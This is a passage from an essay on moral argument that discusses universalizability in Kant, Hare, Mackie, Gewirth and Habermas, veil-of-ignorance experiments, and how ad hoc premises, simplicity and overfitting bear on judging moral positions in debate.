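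Kant did not regard this as a version of the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insisted that the derivation of duties must not refer to anyone's happiness, desires or consent, and he dismissed the golden rule as trivial. One of his complaints was that a criminal could quote it to the court about to sentence him. This is a good objection to careless role reversal. Most of us would not want to go to prison if we were burglars, but that does not show that burglars should go free.

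John Stuart Mill thought Kant never found any real contradictions, and had shown only that universal immorality would have consequences nobody would choose. Korsgaard distinguishes three readings of "contradiction" here. On the logical reading, the act would become inconceivable if everyone did it. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with some natural purpose. On the practical reading, which she defends, the act would stop achieving its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. The borrower fails on this reading because he wants his false promise to get him money but also wills a world in which false promises get nobody any money.

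Promising suits the test because it is a social practice, and people can destroy a practice by abusing it. Killing is not a practice, and it remains possible however often people do it. Korsgaard's example is a mother whose maxim is to kill babies that cry at night more than average, so that she can get enough sleep. Everyone could follow this maxim without logical contradiction, and it's hard to see a practical contradiction either, since the mothers would still get their sleep. A defender of Kant could say that nobody can *will* such a world. But in Kant's system, maxims that fail in this second way give rise to the wider duties, and the duty not to kill a child is as strict as any.

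Kant's first test works best against people who exploit a practice that others keep going, such as liars and free riders. It can also rule out innocent conduct. Onora O'Neill discussed a collector who buys clockwork trains and never sells them. If everyone followed this policy, nobody could buy a train, yet the collector does nothing wrong. One repair is to test the buying and the refusal to sell separately, since everyone could do either. That gives the right answer, but a debater who splits up his own maxim can expect his opponent to ask to do the same.

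### Hare and the debtors

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare wanted an argument that used people's desires, as Kant's was not supposed to, but drew its force from logic. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he claims that moral judgments have two features. They are universalizable, and they are prescriptive, meaning that anyone who sincerely says that a person ought to do something is in effect telling that person to do it. His main example concerns three people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, sets out the reasoning, which has these steps:

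1. B considers the judgment "I ought to put A into prison because he will not pay me."
2. Because moral judgments are universalizable, B must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who does not pay.
3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to imprison him.
4. Because moral judgments are prescriptive, B must then be able to say sincerely, "Let C put me into prison."
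5. B does not want to go to prison and cannot sincerely say this, so he has to withdraw his original judgment.

C doesn't have to exist. Even if B owes nothing to anyone, his judgment commits him to saying "let me be put into prison" about an imaginary case in which he is the debtor. The argument therefore doesn't depend on B's fear of what C will do. B must ignore that he happens to be the creditor while still taking account of what people in each role want, which requires some imagination.

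Hare claims only that B must reject a judgment. B can still say "I will put A into prison", perhaps without making a logical mistake. He can also refuse to make any moral judgment about debtors, or say that imprisoning A is neither required nor wrong. If B uses "ought" in a way that applies only to himself, or that tells nobody to do anything, Hare replies that B has stopped talking about morality. These escapes matter less in a debate than in private life, because a speaker who has agreed to defend a moral position can't win by saying he has none. The exception is the claim that imprisonment is merely *permissible*, since this is a moral position and many real debates are about permissions. B can hold it and accept that C may imprison him, without asking C to do so.

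### How much morality each version assumes

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that "universalization" covers three different procedures. *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* (Meilaender 1980) explains them using the example of a strong man who favours ruthless competition and the survival of the fittest.

| Stage | What the strong man must do | Can he still endorse ruthless competition? |
|---|---|---|
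| First | Ignore the bare fact that he is one person and the weak man is another | Yes, if he allows every strong person to compete in the same way |
| Second | Imagine being in the weak man's position, keeping his own tastes and ideals | Yes, if he values self-reliance so much that he would accept the life of a weak man |
| Third | Imagine being in that position with the weak man's tastes and ideals as well | Only if the rule survives when he counts the weak man's preferences as if they were his own |

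Meilaender thinks that at most the first stage belongs to the logic of moral language, and that the third is plainly itself a moral position. Mackie made a similar point against Hare in an exchange published in *Utility and Rights* (1984), edited by R. G. Frey. He said that Hare's later method used all three stages, but that ordinary moral concepts may involve only the first, or the first two. In his reply, Hare pointed out that a rule permitting rape is formally as universal as one forbidding it. Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, agrees with Mackie that the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to become a utilitarian, but thinks Hare could reach utilitarianism by borrowing some of Mackie's own arguments.

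This seriously limits what a debater can get from universalizability. Almost everyone has to accept the first stage, but it excludes very little. The third stage excludes a great deal, but a speaker who uses it has assumed that everyone's preferences count equally, which her opponent often denies.

Even people who accept the third stage can disagree about what to do next. In an invented example, one policy would leave Jones 12 points better off and Smith 5 points worse off, while another would leave each of them 3 points better off. The first policy has the higher total, 7 to 6. Mackie asked whether somebody who had to be both Smith and Jones, but separately, would tolerate misery as Smith in order to be extravagantly happy as Jones. He thought such a person might sensibly give each of them rights, so that both got "a fair go". Hare answered that a fair go means giving equal weight to everyone's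 equal interests. Swapping places doesn't seem to settle this disagreement, because Mackie and Hare have both already done it.

### Special pleading

Reversing roles works well against special pleading, in which a speaker claims an exemption that he would deny to somebody else in the same position. A government might call it tyranny when its rivals close newspapers but defend its own closures as keeping public order. An employer might insist that workers honour contracts that he breaks himself. Reversing the roles makes such speakers explain why the rule applies only to other people.

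Role reversal also blocks the easiest reply to a consistency argument, which is to name a relevant difference between the two cases. Hare imagined a case identical to the real one except that the speaker occupies the other role. The only difference left to name is who occupies which role, and a speaker who says this difference matters has admitted to special pleading.

A speaker's special pleading is weaker evidence against his *position* than it looks. B may favour prison for debtors only because he is a creditor, and Hare's argument exposes this. But a person who has never lent or borrowed anything could defend the same law because she thinks it makes credit cheaper, and she might be willing to live under it as a debtor. If a view loses only when a hypocrite defends it, the loss is evidence about the speaker. Role reversal puts a position at a structural disadvantage only if the position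 loses even when its defender has nothing personal to gain, and that happens only if hardly anyone could accept it from every role. Slavery is a good candidate, and debtors' prison is a less certain one.

### The fanatic

Hare saw that some people would pass his test while holding terrible views. B might believe so strongly that debtors belong in prison that he says C should imprison him too. Hare called such a person a fanatic. A more disturbing example is a Nazi who sincerely says that if he turned out to be Jewish, the state should kill him as well. He makes no exception for himself, so an opponent can't accuse him of special pleading.

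In *Freedom and Reason* Hare accepted that his argument could not defeat a sincere fanatic, but he expected to meet very few of them. A harsh ideal is easy to affirm while the victim's role is only hypothetical, and he thought that many people would give it up if they vividly imagined being in that role. Lincoln made a similar challenge. According to an editorial note in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, he repeatedly said that people who called slavery a good thing should prove it by becoming slaves. Nobody was likely to accept, but if someone had, his sincerity would have been beyond doubt and slavery would have been just as wrong. An audience might even have found him more persuasive, because people tend to trust a speaker who will suffer for his beliefs.

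From 1972 Hare tried to close this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he came to treat ideals as preferences about how everyone should live. Like any other preference, an ideal has moral weight according to how many people hold it and how strongly. On this view, a fanatic who lets his ideal override other people's stronger desires is guilty of a kind of egoism, even if the ideal isn't selfish.

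If A's dislike of prison has a strength of 10 and B's wish to see debtors punished has a strength of 4, B's ideal loses. But if twelve neighbours also each want A punished with a strength of 1, the total in favour of prison is 16, and A goes to prison even though nobody else's preference is half as strong as his. Hare could reply that such preferences are rarely so widespread, and that a general rule would affect many debtors, all of whom count. That may be true of debtors, but it is less reassuring for a small minority whom a large majority dislikes, and who most need an argument against fanatics. Hare's reply also depends on Mackie's third stage, which a fanatic is not logically required to accept.

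### Rules that fit one person

A speaker can also try to pass the test by adding details to his rule until it benefits nobody else. In Paul Guyer's example, a red-haired man called Ignatz MacGillicuddy has the maxim of robbing any bank northeast of his house that is open at 5 p.m. on a Thursday, provided that he is red-haired and has that name. The banking system would survive if every red-haired Ignatz MacGillicuddy followed this maxim.

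One Kantian reply is that a maxim should leave out details such as the agent's name. A maxim states the conditions under which a person will act, and MacGillicuddy always has his own name, so making it a condition could never stop him from robbing a bank. On this view, we should test the maxim without the name. Another reply addresses details about the victim, as in a maxim of making a false promise to one named lender on one particular Tuesday. If everyone acted on that maxim, everyone would know about it, including the lender, who would refuse to lend that day.

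Hare distinguished universal rules from general ones, so he could not simply demand broader rules. A universal rule refers to no particular individual, and a general rule covers a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is universal although it is much more specific than "Always tell the truth", and specific rules are often better. For example, a doctor may need a rule about patients with a rare combination of illnesses that only one person in her town has.

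Instead, he relied on reversing roles. Suppose B says that a creditor who is left-handed, was born in Leeds and owns a grey horse may imprison his debtors. B then has to consider a case in which he cannot pay his own debt and his creditor has all these features. If he rejects the rule in that case, he does not really think that the features matter. B might object that he would feel differently if he were the debtor, but that this is only hypothetical. Lemasters reports that Hare therefore wanted B to be asked "What do you say?" and not "What would you say?" B has to give his present opinion of the imaginary case, which must be consistent with his view of the real one.

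This rules out most tailored rules, but it relies on Mackie's second stage. B could accept the first stage and say that he has no reason to care about a world in which he is somebody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare had to hold, in order to answer this, that "I might be Napoleon" states a real possibility, and that to suppose it is already to prescribe, other things being equal, that Napoleon's wishes be satisfied within that supposition. Few philosophers have agreed with him.

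### Favouring one's own children

Some defensible views look like special pleading to a hostile listener. A mother who spends thousands of pounds on her daughter's education and nothing on her neighbour's daughter treats two similar girls very differently, and her reason, "because she's mine", seems to refer to a particular person. But she can restate it as the rule that all parents may give priority to their own children. This rule refers to no particular person, and she can accept it when her neighbour follows it.

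But a corrupt official who gives jobs to his nephews can do the same. He can say that all officials may favour their own relatives, and he may sincerely not resent it when others do. Both he and the mother therefore pass the first stage of universalization. Imagining the other roles does not easily separate them either, because the neglected applicant has a complaint and the neighbour's daughter may have one too. To distinguish the mother from the official, we need a view about what parents owe their children and what officials owe the public, and neither universalizing nor imagining the other roles provides one.

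Hare replies by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. An impartial thinker who counted everyone's preferences equally would notice that children do better when their parents are especially devoted to them, so she would encourage people to develop this devotion rather than weigh everyone's preferences each time they act. Partiality in daily life then has an impartial justification. Meilaender objects to a similar argument by Henry Sidgwick, that we should concentrate our kindness on a few people because we can't do much good to many. He says such a view makes a parent resemble a public functionary in charge of certain members of the population. It does seem odd for a father to love his son because this is an efficient way to distribute kindness. But Hare can say that the father needn't think about the justification at all, and that we can use it to judge when partiality has gone too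 far. By that test, the official acts wrongly, since the public does worse when officials hire their nephews.

Kantians reply more simply that helping others is one of Kant's wider duties, which leaves each person some freedom to choose whom to help and how much, so the mother uses a freedom that everybody has. Meilaender goes further, arguing that universalizability applies only to a limited set of basic duties. He discusses Captain Oates, who walked out of a tent in the Antarctic to die, apparently to give his companions a better chance. The philosopher W. D. Hudson, defending Hare, thought that if Oates believed he ought to go, he was committed to blaming anyone in the same position who stayed. Meilaender doubts this, because we would condemn anybody who killed his companions for their food, without asking about his ideals, but we don't condemn people who fail to do what Oates did.

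Alasdair MacIntyre similarly imagined a pacifist who says that he ought not to fight but can't criticise others who do. Don Locke, another of Hare's critics, replied to this kind of example that judging an act wrong is different from blaming the person who does it, so the pacifist could think soldiers act wrongly without blaming them. This reply saves universalizability, but Locke also thought the principle defended in this way was trivial, because it amounts to little more than the claim that cases are alike unless they differ.

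### Can anyone contradict himself by denying morality?

If some moral positions were self-contradictory, a skilled opponent could defeat even a fanatic. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that everyone who acts is logically committed to respecting other people's freedom and well-being. Anyone who acts has some purpose that she regards as good. She can't achieve her purposes without some freedom and well-being, so she must regard these as necessary goods. Gewirth concludes that she must claim a right to them, since otherwise she would have to accept that other people may take them away. She claims this right on the ground that she is an agent with purposes. Other people are too, so by universalizability she must grant them the same right.

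The final move needs only Mackie's first stage, which gives the argument much of its appeal. Most critics attack the step before it, from "I must have freedom" to "I have a right to freedom". Bernard Williams pointed out that someone may want his freedom and fight for it without believing that others do wrong if they take it. If he universalizes, he concludes that every agent must want freedom and may fight for it, which describes a struggle in which nobody has any rights. Gewirth's defenders reply that an agent who denies having a right to freedom must agree that others may interfere with him, which contradicts his need for freedom. But he can decline to say whether they may, because he doesn't think in those terms, and Gewirth needed to show that he must think in them.

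Jürgen Habermas starts from argument instead of action, which makes his view especially relevant to debates. He holds that anyone who seriously tries to convince others presupposes certain rules, for example that every competent person may take part, that anyone may question any claim, and that nobody may use force. Lying can make someone believe a thing without convincing her of it, which is why "I finally convinced her by lying" sounds odd. Someone who argues against the rules of argument therefore relies on them, which Habermas calls a performative contradiction. He derives a principle he calls U from these rules and an idea of what it means to justify a norm. According to U, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences for everyone's interests if people generally followed it.

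Albrecht Wellmer and others have raised the main objection, which is that rules for conducting an argument don't tell people how to behave once it is over. A slaveholder who debated with a slave might have to let him speak, answer his points and refrain from threatening him, but it doesn't follow that he must free the slave afterwards. He might also debate slavery only with other slaveholders. Habermas would say that such a debate fails to justify anything to the people it leaves out, but the slaveholders were not trying to justify anything to them. Habermas's argument does give anyone who hopes to learn from debates a reason to distrust the verdicts of those that exclude the people most affected, whether or not excluding them involves a contradiction.

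### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

John Rawls proposed a way of reversing all the roles at once. People choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it, so they can't favour themselves. According to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, many people consider the resulting choice fair because nobody can gain an unfair advantage from the process.

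In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested how this kind of reasoning affects people's judgments. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants and preregistered four of them. People in the veil condition first considered a dilemma while imagining they did not know which of the affected people they would be, and said what they would want. They then answered the ordinary version of the dilemma. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had not done the first exercise.

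One dilemma was the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Other experiments used a medical dilemma, a choice between giving real money to a more effective or a less effective charity, and a policy on whether self-driving cars should protect their passengers or the greater number of people. In all of them, people who had first reasoned behind the veil gave more utilitarian answers. Further conditions suggested that the effect was not explained by practice with probabilities or by just taking another person's perspective.

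This shift in the answers is not surprising. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge case has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a 1 in 6 chance if he isn't, so anyone who mainly wants to live will prefer the push. The economist John Harsanyi used equal chances in the 1950s to argue for a form of utilitarianism. Rawls refused to let people behind his veil assume equal chances, and he thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. Participants who follow the instructions in the experiments do assume equal chances, so they have already accepted most of Harsanyi's argument.

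Whether this is progress towards the truth probably depends on the dilemma. People who expect to ride in self-driving cars have a personal stake in how the cars behave, so hiding their role could remove a real bias. The participants who judged the footbridge case had no such stake, because they were neither on the bridge nor on the track. People who disapprove of the push usually seem to object to the pushing itself. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of attitudes to rationing care for newborn babies, an overwhelming majority of respondents chose to send a lifeboat to five people rather than one, without being asked to reason from behind a veil. A person comparing her chances of survival behind the veil has no particular reason to care whether she would die from a push or from a trolley. If it matters morally how people die, the exercise led participants to neglect something relevant.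 Utilitarians think it doesn't matter, so they can regard the result as a correction.

Other experiments with the veil have moved people towards a rival theory. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. The assistant could either raise the group's total or give priority to the worst off. People who didn't know their own position favoured helping the worst off more often than people who did. They also explained their choice in terms of fairness more often, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain their choices. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues, however, that cognitive biases affect reasoning behind the veil just as they affect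 reasoning from moral principles.

Hiding people's roles made their judgments more utilitarian in one set of experiments and closer to Rawls's theory in the other. Both shifts may have made people less selfish, but where the two theories conflict, at least one shift must have moved people away from the right answer. A debater who asks an audience to reason behind the veil of ignorance can influence the result by choosing which options to describe and whether to mention the odds.

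## Needing fewer ad hoc premises

A speaker can often save a position from a counterexample by adding a premise. Suppose a Victorian landowner argues that only men with property should vote in his town, because only they have a lasting stake in it. His opponent mentions a tenant who has lived there for forty years, and he replies that tenants can leave whenever they like. She mentions an owner who lives abroad, and he replies that absent owners keep themselves well informed. When she asks about married women who own houses, he says that their husbands vote for them, and when she asks about widows, he says that their sons do. If his only reason for believing these claims is that his position needs them, they are ad hoc premises.

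False positions should need more of this rescuing, as long as the audience judges most cases correctly. If an audience judges twenty cases with 90% accuracy, a true rule, which gives the right verdict in all twenty, conflicts with the audience in about two. A false rule that gets six of the twenty wrong conflicts with the audience in about seven, because the audience is usually right about those six and occasionally wrong about the other fourteen. Its defender has more than three times as many conflicts to explain away. As with consistency arguments, this difference disappears if the audience's judgments are no better than chance.

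### What each extra premise costs

Suppose a judge gives each of the landowner's four replies a credence of 0.8, and that the replies are independent, so learning that one is true would not change her confidence in the others. The probability that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. His position also depends on his original claim about having a stake in the town, so her credence in the whole position should be at most 0.41. If she gives that claim a credence of 0.7, and it is independent of the replies, the figure falls to about 0.29. She should therefore think his position is probably false, even though she found each reply fairly convincing.

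The result changes if the premises are connected. In every row of this table, each premise taken alone still has a credence of 0.8.

| How the four premises are related | Credence that all four are true |
|---|---|
| No two of them can be false together | 0.20 |
| Independent | 0.41 |
| Each is 95% likely if the earlier ones are true | 0.69 |
| All true or all false together | 0.80 |

The landowner's claims about husbands and sons support each other, because both follow from the idea that men look after the interests of their female relatives. Someone who accepts the claim about husbands will probably accept the one about sons, so adding it makes his argument only slightly less plausible. But an opponent who refutes the shared idea removes both premises.

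These figures apply to the position as the landowner defends it. His voting rule could still be right for some reason he has not thought of, so refuting one of his premises defeats his argument but does not necessarily show that the rule is wrong.

### Positions with very few premises

Having few premises isn't enough to make a moral position a good one. "Everything is permitted" is one short sentence and never needs an exception, but it implies that torturing a child for fun is permitted. As Beckstead (2013) points out in a doctoral dissertation on the importance of the far future, a claim can't be more probable than anything it implies. A judge who gives a credence of 1% to the claim that such torture is permitted can therefore give the whole position no more than 1%.

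Egoism, the view that people ought to do whatever is best for themselves, is nearly as short. It implies that the man at Singer's pond should let the child drown if he would rather keep his suit and nobody will ever know. An egoist can keep his position simple by accepting this. Otherwise, he can say that guilt would ruin the man's life, or that such secrets always come out. These are extra premises, and his opponent can respond by describing a man who feels no guilt and is leaving the country tomorrow. Egoism needs few premises only if its defender accepts conclusions that most audiences reject.

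Adding exceptions to a moral rule can make it much more credible, even if the rule then looks more complicated. The rule that killing is always wrong also implies that killing in self-defence is wrong. If a judge is 95% sure that killing in self-defence is permissible, she can give that rule a credence of at most 5%, while a prohibition with exceptions for self-defence and war could have a credence as high as 95%.

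A speaker can also use an exception to withdraw a claim. If she says only that killing is wrong outside self-defence and war, and takes no view about those two cases, then her position follows from the pacifist's and must be at least as probable. But it also has less content, and she no longer has anything to tell a soldier. A debater who withdraws from every case his opponent mentions ends up with a very safe position that gives hardly any guidance. So when a speaker announces an exception, a judge should ask whether he has added a claim that could be false or dropped one he had promised to defend.

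### Fitting a curve to moral judgments

Counting premises leaves out how many of the audience's judgments a position contradicts. Scientists face the same trade-off between simplicity and fit when they draw a curve through measurements that contain errors. A straight line might pass close to most of the points without hitting any, while a polynomial with seven adjustable numbers might hit every point by swinging up and down between them. The polynomial usually predicts the next measurement worse because it fits the errors as well as the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. The opposite mistake, underfitting, is to keep a very simple curve when the data clearly support a different one.

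Beckstead claims that this analysis applies literally to ethics. Moral theories are the curves and moral intuitions are the measurements, which contain errors because people have biases and use mental shortcuts. A theory that matches every intuition therefore probably matches some of the errors. In the twenty-case example, the true rule conflicts with the audience's judgment in two cases, and the audience is wrong in both. If the rule's defender adds an exception for each case, her rule fits every judgment but becomes false. The defender of "everything is permitted" makes the opposite mistake, because he ignores a great many judgments that are unlikely all to be errors.

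How closely a moral theory should fit our intuitions depends on how much error they contain. In Beckstead's account, a thinker's final credence in a theory depends on how plausible it was beforehand and on how well it predicts her intuitions. The more error she expects in her intuitions, the more she should rely on prior plausibility, which reflects her background theories, her hunches and whatever weight she gives to simplicity. Beckstead says that people who already value simplicity should rely on it more once they see how unreliable moral judgment is, though he doesn't try to prove that it deserves any weight. For example, someone might be torn between the Doctrine of Double Effect, which treats intending harm as worse than foreseeing it as a side effect, and a more complicated theory in the style of Frances Kamm, which matches our intuitions better. Expecting more error should move her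 towards Double Effect.

It also follows that a single counterexample shouldn't usually make us reject a good theory. Suppose that other evidence makes a theory 80% likely, and that an intuition of a kind that is right 60% of the time then counts against it. Even if the intuition's verdict must be true if the theory is false, the theory's odds fall only from 4:1 to about 2.7:1, or 73%. Ten variations on the same case may add almost no further evidence. Beckstead compares them to readings from a compass that somebody has set to point roughly where it happened to point once before, so that looking at it more often doesn't help. Several different kinds of counterexample are much stronger evidence against a theory, and so is a single one that is bad enough. For example, average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, implies that we can improve a hell by adding many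 people who suffer slightly less than those already there. Beckstead thinks this would be a very strong reason for somebody who hadn't considered such cases to abandon the theory.

McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, objects that simpler models help scientists by ignoring random noise, whereas unreliable intuitions usually come from systematic bias, which simplicity does not correct. If everyone in the landowner's town thinks that women's interests matter less than men's, the simplest theory that fits their judgments will probably say so too. Beckstead agrees that moral errors are biased, and takes this as a reason to rely on priors. That seems right, but it helps simple theories only if we have some other reason to expect moral truth to be simple. Even in prediction, complexity can be an advantage. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham’s razor* (2025) describes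 how very complex AI models have begun to outperform simpler ones.

### Do the scientific reasons for simplicity apply to ethics?

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examined why simplicity is a good sign in science and everyday life before asking whether it is one in philosophy. In one of his examples, your lamp and computer go off at the same moment. A power cut is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash, because two separate failures would be unlikely to happen together. Now suppose you come home after six months away and find both off. A power cut is still the simpler explanation, but it would have had to start within the last few hours, whereas the bulb and the computer could have failed at any time in those six months. The more complicated explanation is now more likely, and it would be odd to give the power cut extra credit for being simple.

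Huemer found four explanations for why simpler theories tend to be better in science, and applied them to two debates in metaphysics. One is between physicalists, who think the mind is wholly physical, and dualists, who do not. The other is about whether properties such as redness exist in addition to red things. None of the explanations favoured the simpler side. For example, a dualist can adjust his theory to any discovery about the brain by proposing new laws that connect it with the mind, but a physicalist can adjust hers just as freely by changing which brain states she matches with which mental states. Huemer concluded that simplicity of this kind typically has no evidential value in philosophy. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, says that Elliott Sober also reached negative conclusions. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes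 further and denies that simpler theories are more probable, other things being equal, in any field.

Huemer was discussing how many kinds of thing exist, which is a different matter from how many exceptions a moral rule has, and he allowed that other philosophical arguments from simplicity might do better. His four explanations give mixed results when we apply them to moral exceptions:

- **Track record.** Scientists who prefer simple theories have had great success, which suggests that the preference leads to truth. Ethics has no comparable list of confirmed theories, so this gives no support.
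- **No upper limit.** There is a simplest theory but no most complicated one, and the probabilities of all the theories must add up to 1, so they have to shrink towards zero as complexity grows without limit. This does apply to moral rules, since a speaker can always add another exception. But it only means that rules with enormous numbers of exceptions are improbable, and doesn't show that three exceptions are worse than two.
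- **Numbers of rivals.** There are more complicated theories than simple ones, so each complicated one gets a smaller share of the probability. If there are ten possible exceptions to a rule, there is one version with no exceptions and there are 210 versions with exactly four. If morality is as likely to contain four exceptions as none, each four-exception version starts out 210 times less probable than the simple rule. That sounds decisive, but two independent case judgments, each 95% reliable, favour a version that fits them over one that doesn't by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1.
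- **Risk.** A theory that could accommodate any result deserves little credit for accommodating the actual one. Suppose that one theory allows only two of four possible results and another allows all four, with each treating the results it allows as equally likely. If one of the two results occurs, it supports the more restrictive theory twice as strongly.

Huemer finds the argument from risk the most promising in science, and it probably works best in ethics as well. "Killing is wrong unless there is a good enough reason" is compatible with any verdict about any killing, so its agreement with our verdicts doesn't support it. A rule that names self-defence and war as exceptions in advance could conflict with our judgment of the next case, so it gains support if it doesn't. On this argument, a speaker loses credibility if he is free to add exceptions whenever he needs them, but not merely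 because his rule has several.

### Ross and the particularists

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought that moral theorists had been too keen on simplicity. His main target in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross 1930) is the view that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001. The theory tells us to break the promise, but Ross thought that hardly anyone would agree on reflection. In his view, a theory's agreement with the facts matters more than its simplicity. By facts he meant the moral convictions of thoughtful people, which he compared to a scientist's observations. He thought some of these convictions were illusions, but he would reject one only if it conflicted with others that survive reflection better.

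Ross's own theory has several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, repay kindness, do good and avoid harming people. He called them prima facie duties, because each counts in favour of an act but another may outweigh it. The theory therefore needs fewer exceptions than it might seem to. When a man breaks a trivial promise in order to help the victims of an accident, his duty to keep the promise still counts, but helping the victims counts for more, so the theory doesn't need an exception to the duty to keep promises.

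Critics complained that this was not much of a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) quotes H. W. B. Joseph's objection that our duties are not "a heap of unrelated obligations", and John Rawls's that a view with no method for weighing its principles is only "half a conception". Henry Sidgwick had earlier thought that philosophers should systematise common-sense morality and correct it in the process. Another version of the complaint doesn't depend on preferring systematic theories. Ross gives no rule for weighing duties against each other, so his theory can fit almost any verdict in a case where they conflict. By the argument from risk, it gets little credit for fitting the verdicts we reach in those cases, although it gets some for ruling out the claim that a promise counts for nothing.

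Another defence of simple theories is that they explain why the exceptions fall where they do. In 1932 W. A. Pickard-Cambridge described three promises that most people think no longer bind. A man promises to replace a violin string for a friend, who then falls ill and can never play again. A rich miser disguised as a pauper gets somebody to promise him money. A man who really is poor gets the same promise, then wins a lottery before the money is due. Ross had a different answer to each: the first promise had an unspoken condition, the miser had broken an implied agreement to tell the truth, and the third promise was to pay a *poor* man. Pickard-Cambridge could say in all three cases that keeping the promise would do no good.

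That is a real advantage, but Ross answered with a difficult case. A dying man gives his property to a friend, who promises to pass it on to a third person who knows nothing about it. The friend realises that someone else could make better use of the property, and that nobody would ever find out if he broke his promise. If only good results matter, he should break it, a conclusion Ross called outrageous. Pickard-Cambridge's single principle explains three exceptions, but it also seems to allow a fourth that it shouldn't.

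Particularists go further than Ross and doubt that morality depends on principles at all. They think exceptions to moral principles are common and that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* puts it, "exceptions to exceptions are not unusual". Ross accepted general principles about which features count for or against an act, but the particularist Jonathan Dancy questions even these. For example, somebody's enjoyment of an act usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment arguably makes the torture worse. A cautious version of particularism allows that some true principles may exist but holds that a good moral judge doesn't need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes this as perhaps the strongest defensible version.

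If particularists are right that moral reasons don't follow general rules, a speaker whose rule keeps running into exceptions may be right about every case and wrong only to look for a rule. The number of exceptions would then be poor evidence against her verdicts. But a speaker with a false verdict could also say that his case is special. A particularist can still ask him which feature makes it special and why that feature matters here, but she can't insist that it matter in the same way elsewhere, so his verdict is easier to defend. Particularism therefore weakens this source of advantage for true positions.

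### Telling a principled exception from an ad hoc one

An exception is principled if there is good reason to accept it apart from the counterexample that prompted it. Cutting people open is wrong, but surgeons may do it, and the usual reason is that the patient has agreed. Consent also explains why tattooists may use needles and why a surgeon may not operate on an adult who refuses. The exception for self-defence explains other cases too. If a person may use force because someone is attacking her, it makes sense that a bystander may help her and that she must stop once the attacker has run away.

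The same idea partly supports the exception for war, since it explains why soldiers may shoot at enemy soldiers but not at those soldiers' children. But a man defending his country against an invasion has not wrongly attacked anyone, and many people think the invading soldiers do no wrong by shooting at him. Extending the exception to the invaders requires a further premise, perhaps that soldiers on both sides have accepted the risk, which is hard to maintain for conscripts because they were forced to serve.

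A judge can test whether a premise is ad hoc without knowing which position is true. She can ask the speaker for the reason behind his exception, and then what that reason implies about new cases, before his opponent raises them. The landowner said that widows need no vote because their sons vote for them, which implies that widows without sons should have the vote. If he immediately finds another reason to exclude them, his real commitment is to the exclusion, and the reasons are ad hoc. Suppose instead that a speaker commits himself on five new yes-or-no cases and agrees with the judge's firm opinion on all five. Chance alone would produce that result only about 3% of the time.

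Scientists deal with the same problem in a similar way. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier reconciled the theory with the observations by proposing an unseen planet. Huemer notes that Le Verrier could adjust the planet's mass and orbit to fit the data. Astronomers looked where he told them to and found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and the oddity was not explained until Einstein's theory of gravity. Both proposals defended Newton's theory and made predictions, and astronomers could tell which was right only by looking.

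Moral theories are hard to check against observation. Powers points out in *Moral Overfitting* that anyone can see a forecast of clouds was wrong when the sky is clear, but it is much less obvious when a moral theory has given a wrong answer. For this reason Powers would use simplicity only to break ties, and recommends being more careful about which cases we fit our theories to. A simple description, such as a choice between harming one person and letting many die, generates the standard trolley cases. It doesn't obviously generate Kamm's case in which a runaway trolley and a deadly tractor both threaten the same five people, and diverting the trolley makes it hit a person whose body stops the tractor. Powers suggests that we might decline to revise a theory to fit a case like that. This is sensible advice for someone working alone, but in a debate it gives each side an excuse to dismiss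 awkward counterexamples as too strange to count.

Powers's main example shows how much the judge's other beliefs matter. Kant held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, yet he also defended the husband's superiority in marriage. Powers interprets this superiority as an ad hoc addition that makes Kant's theory fit the customs of his time. Kant might have noticed that it made a general principle more specific and complicated, but so does the justified exception that lets parents make decisions for young children. Asking about new cases doesn't help either, because the husband's superiority has many further implications, such as that women may be paid less and kept out of public life. We regard these implications as further mistakes, but a judge in Königsberg in the 1790s would probably have accepted them all and asked the defender of equal marriage to explain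 why so many respectable institutions were wrong.

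## Surviving cross-examination

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues with Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, about whether a wrongdoer can be happy. Polus's example is Archelaus, who murdered his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother to become king of Macedon. Polus thinks such a man is happy as long as nobody punishes him, whereas Socrates thinks that escaping punishment makes him even more miserable. When Polus says sarcastically that this claim will be harder to disprove than Socrates' previous one, Socrates replies that it will be impossible, "for who can disprove the truth?"

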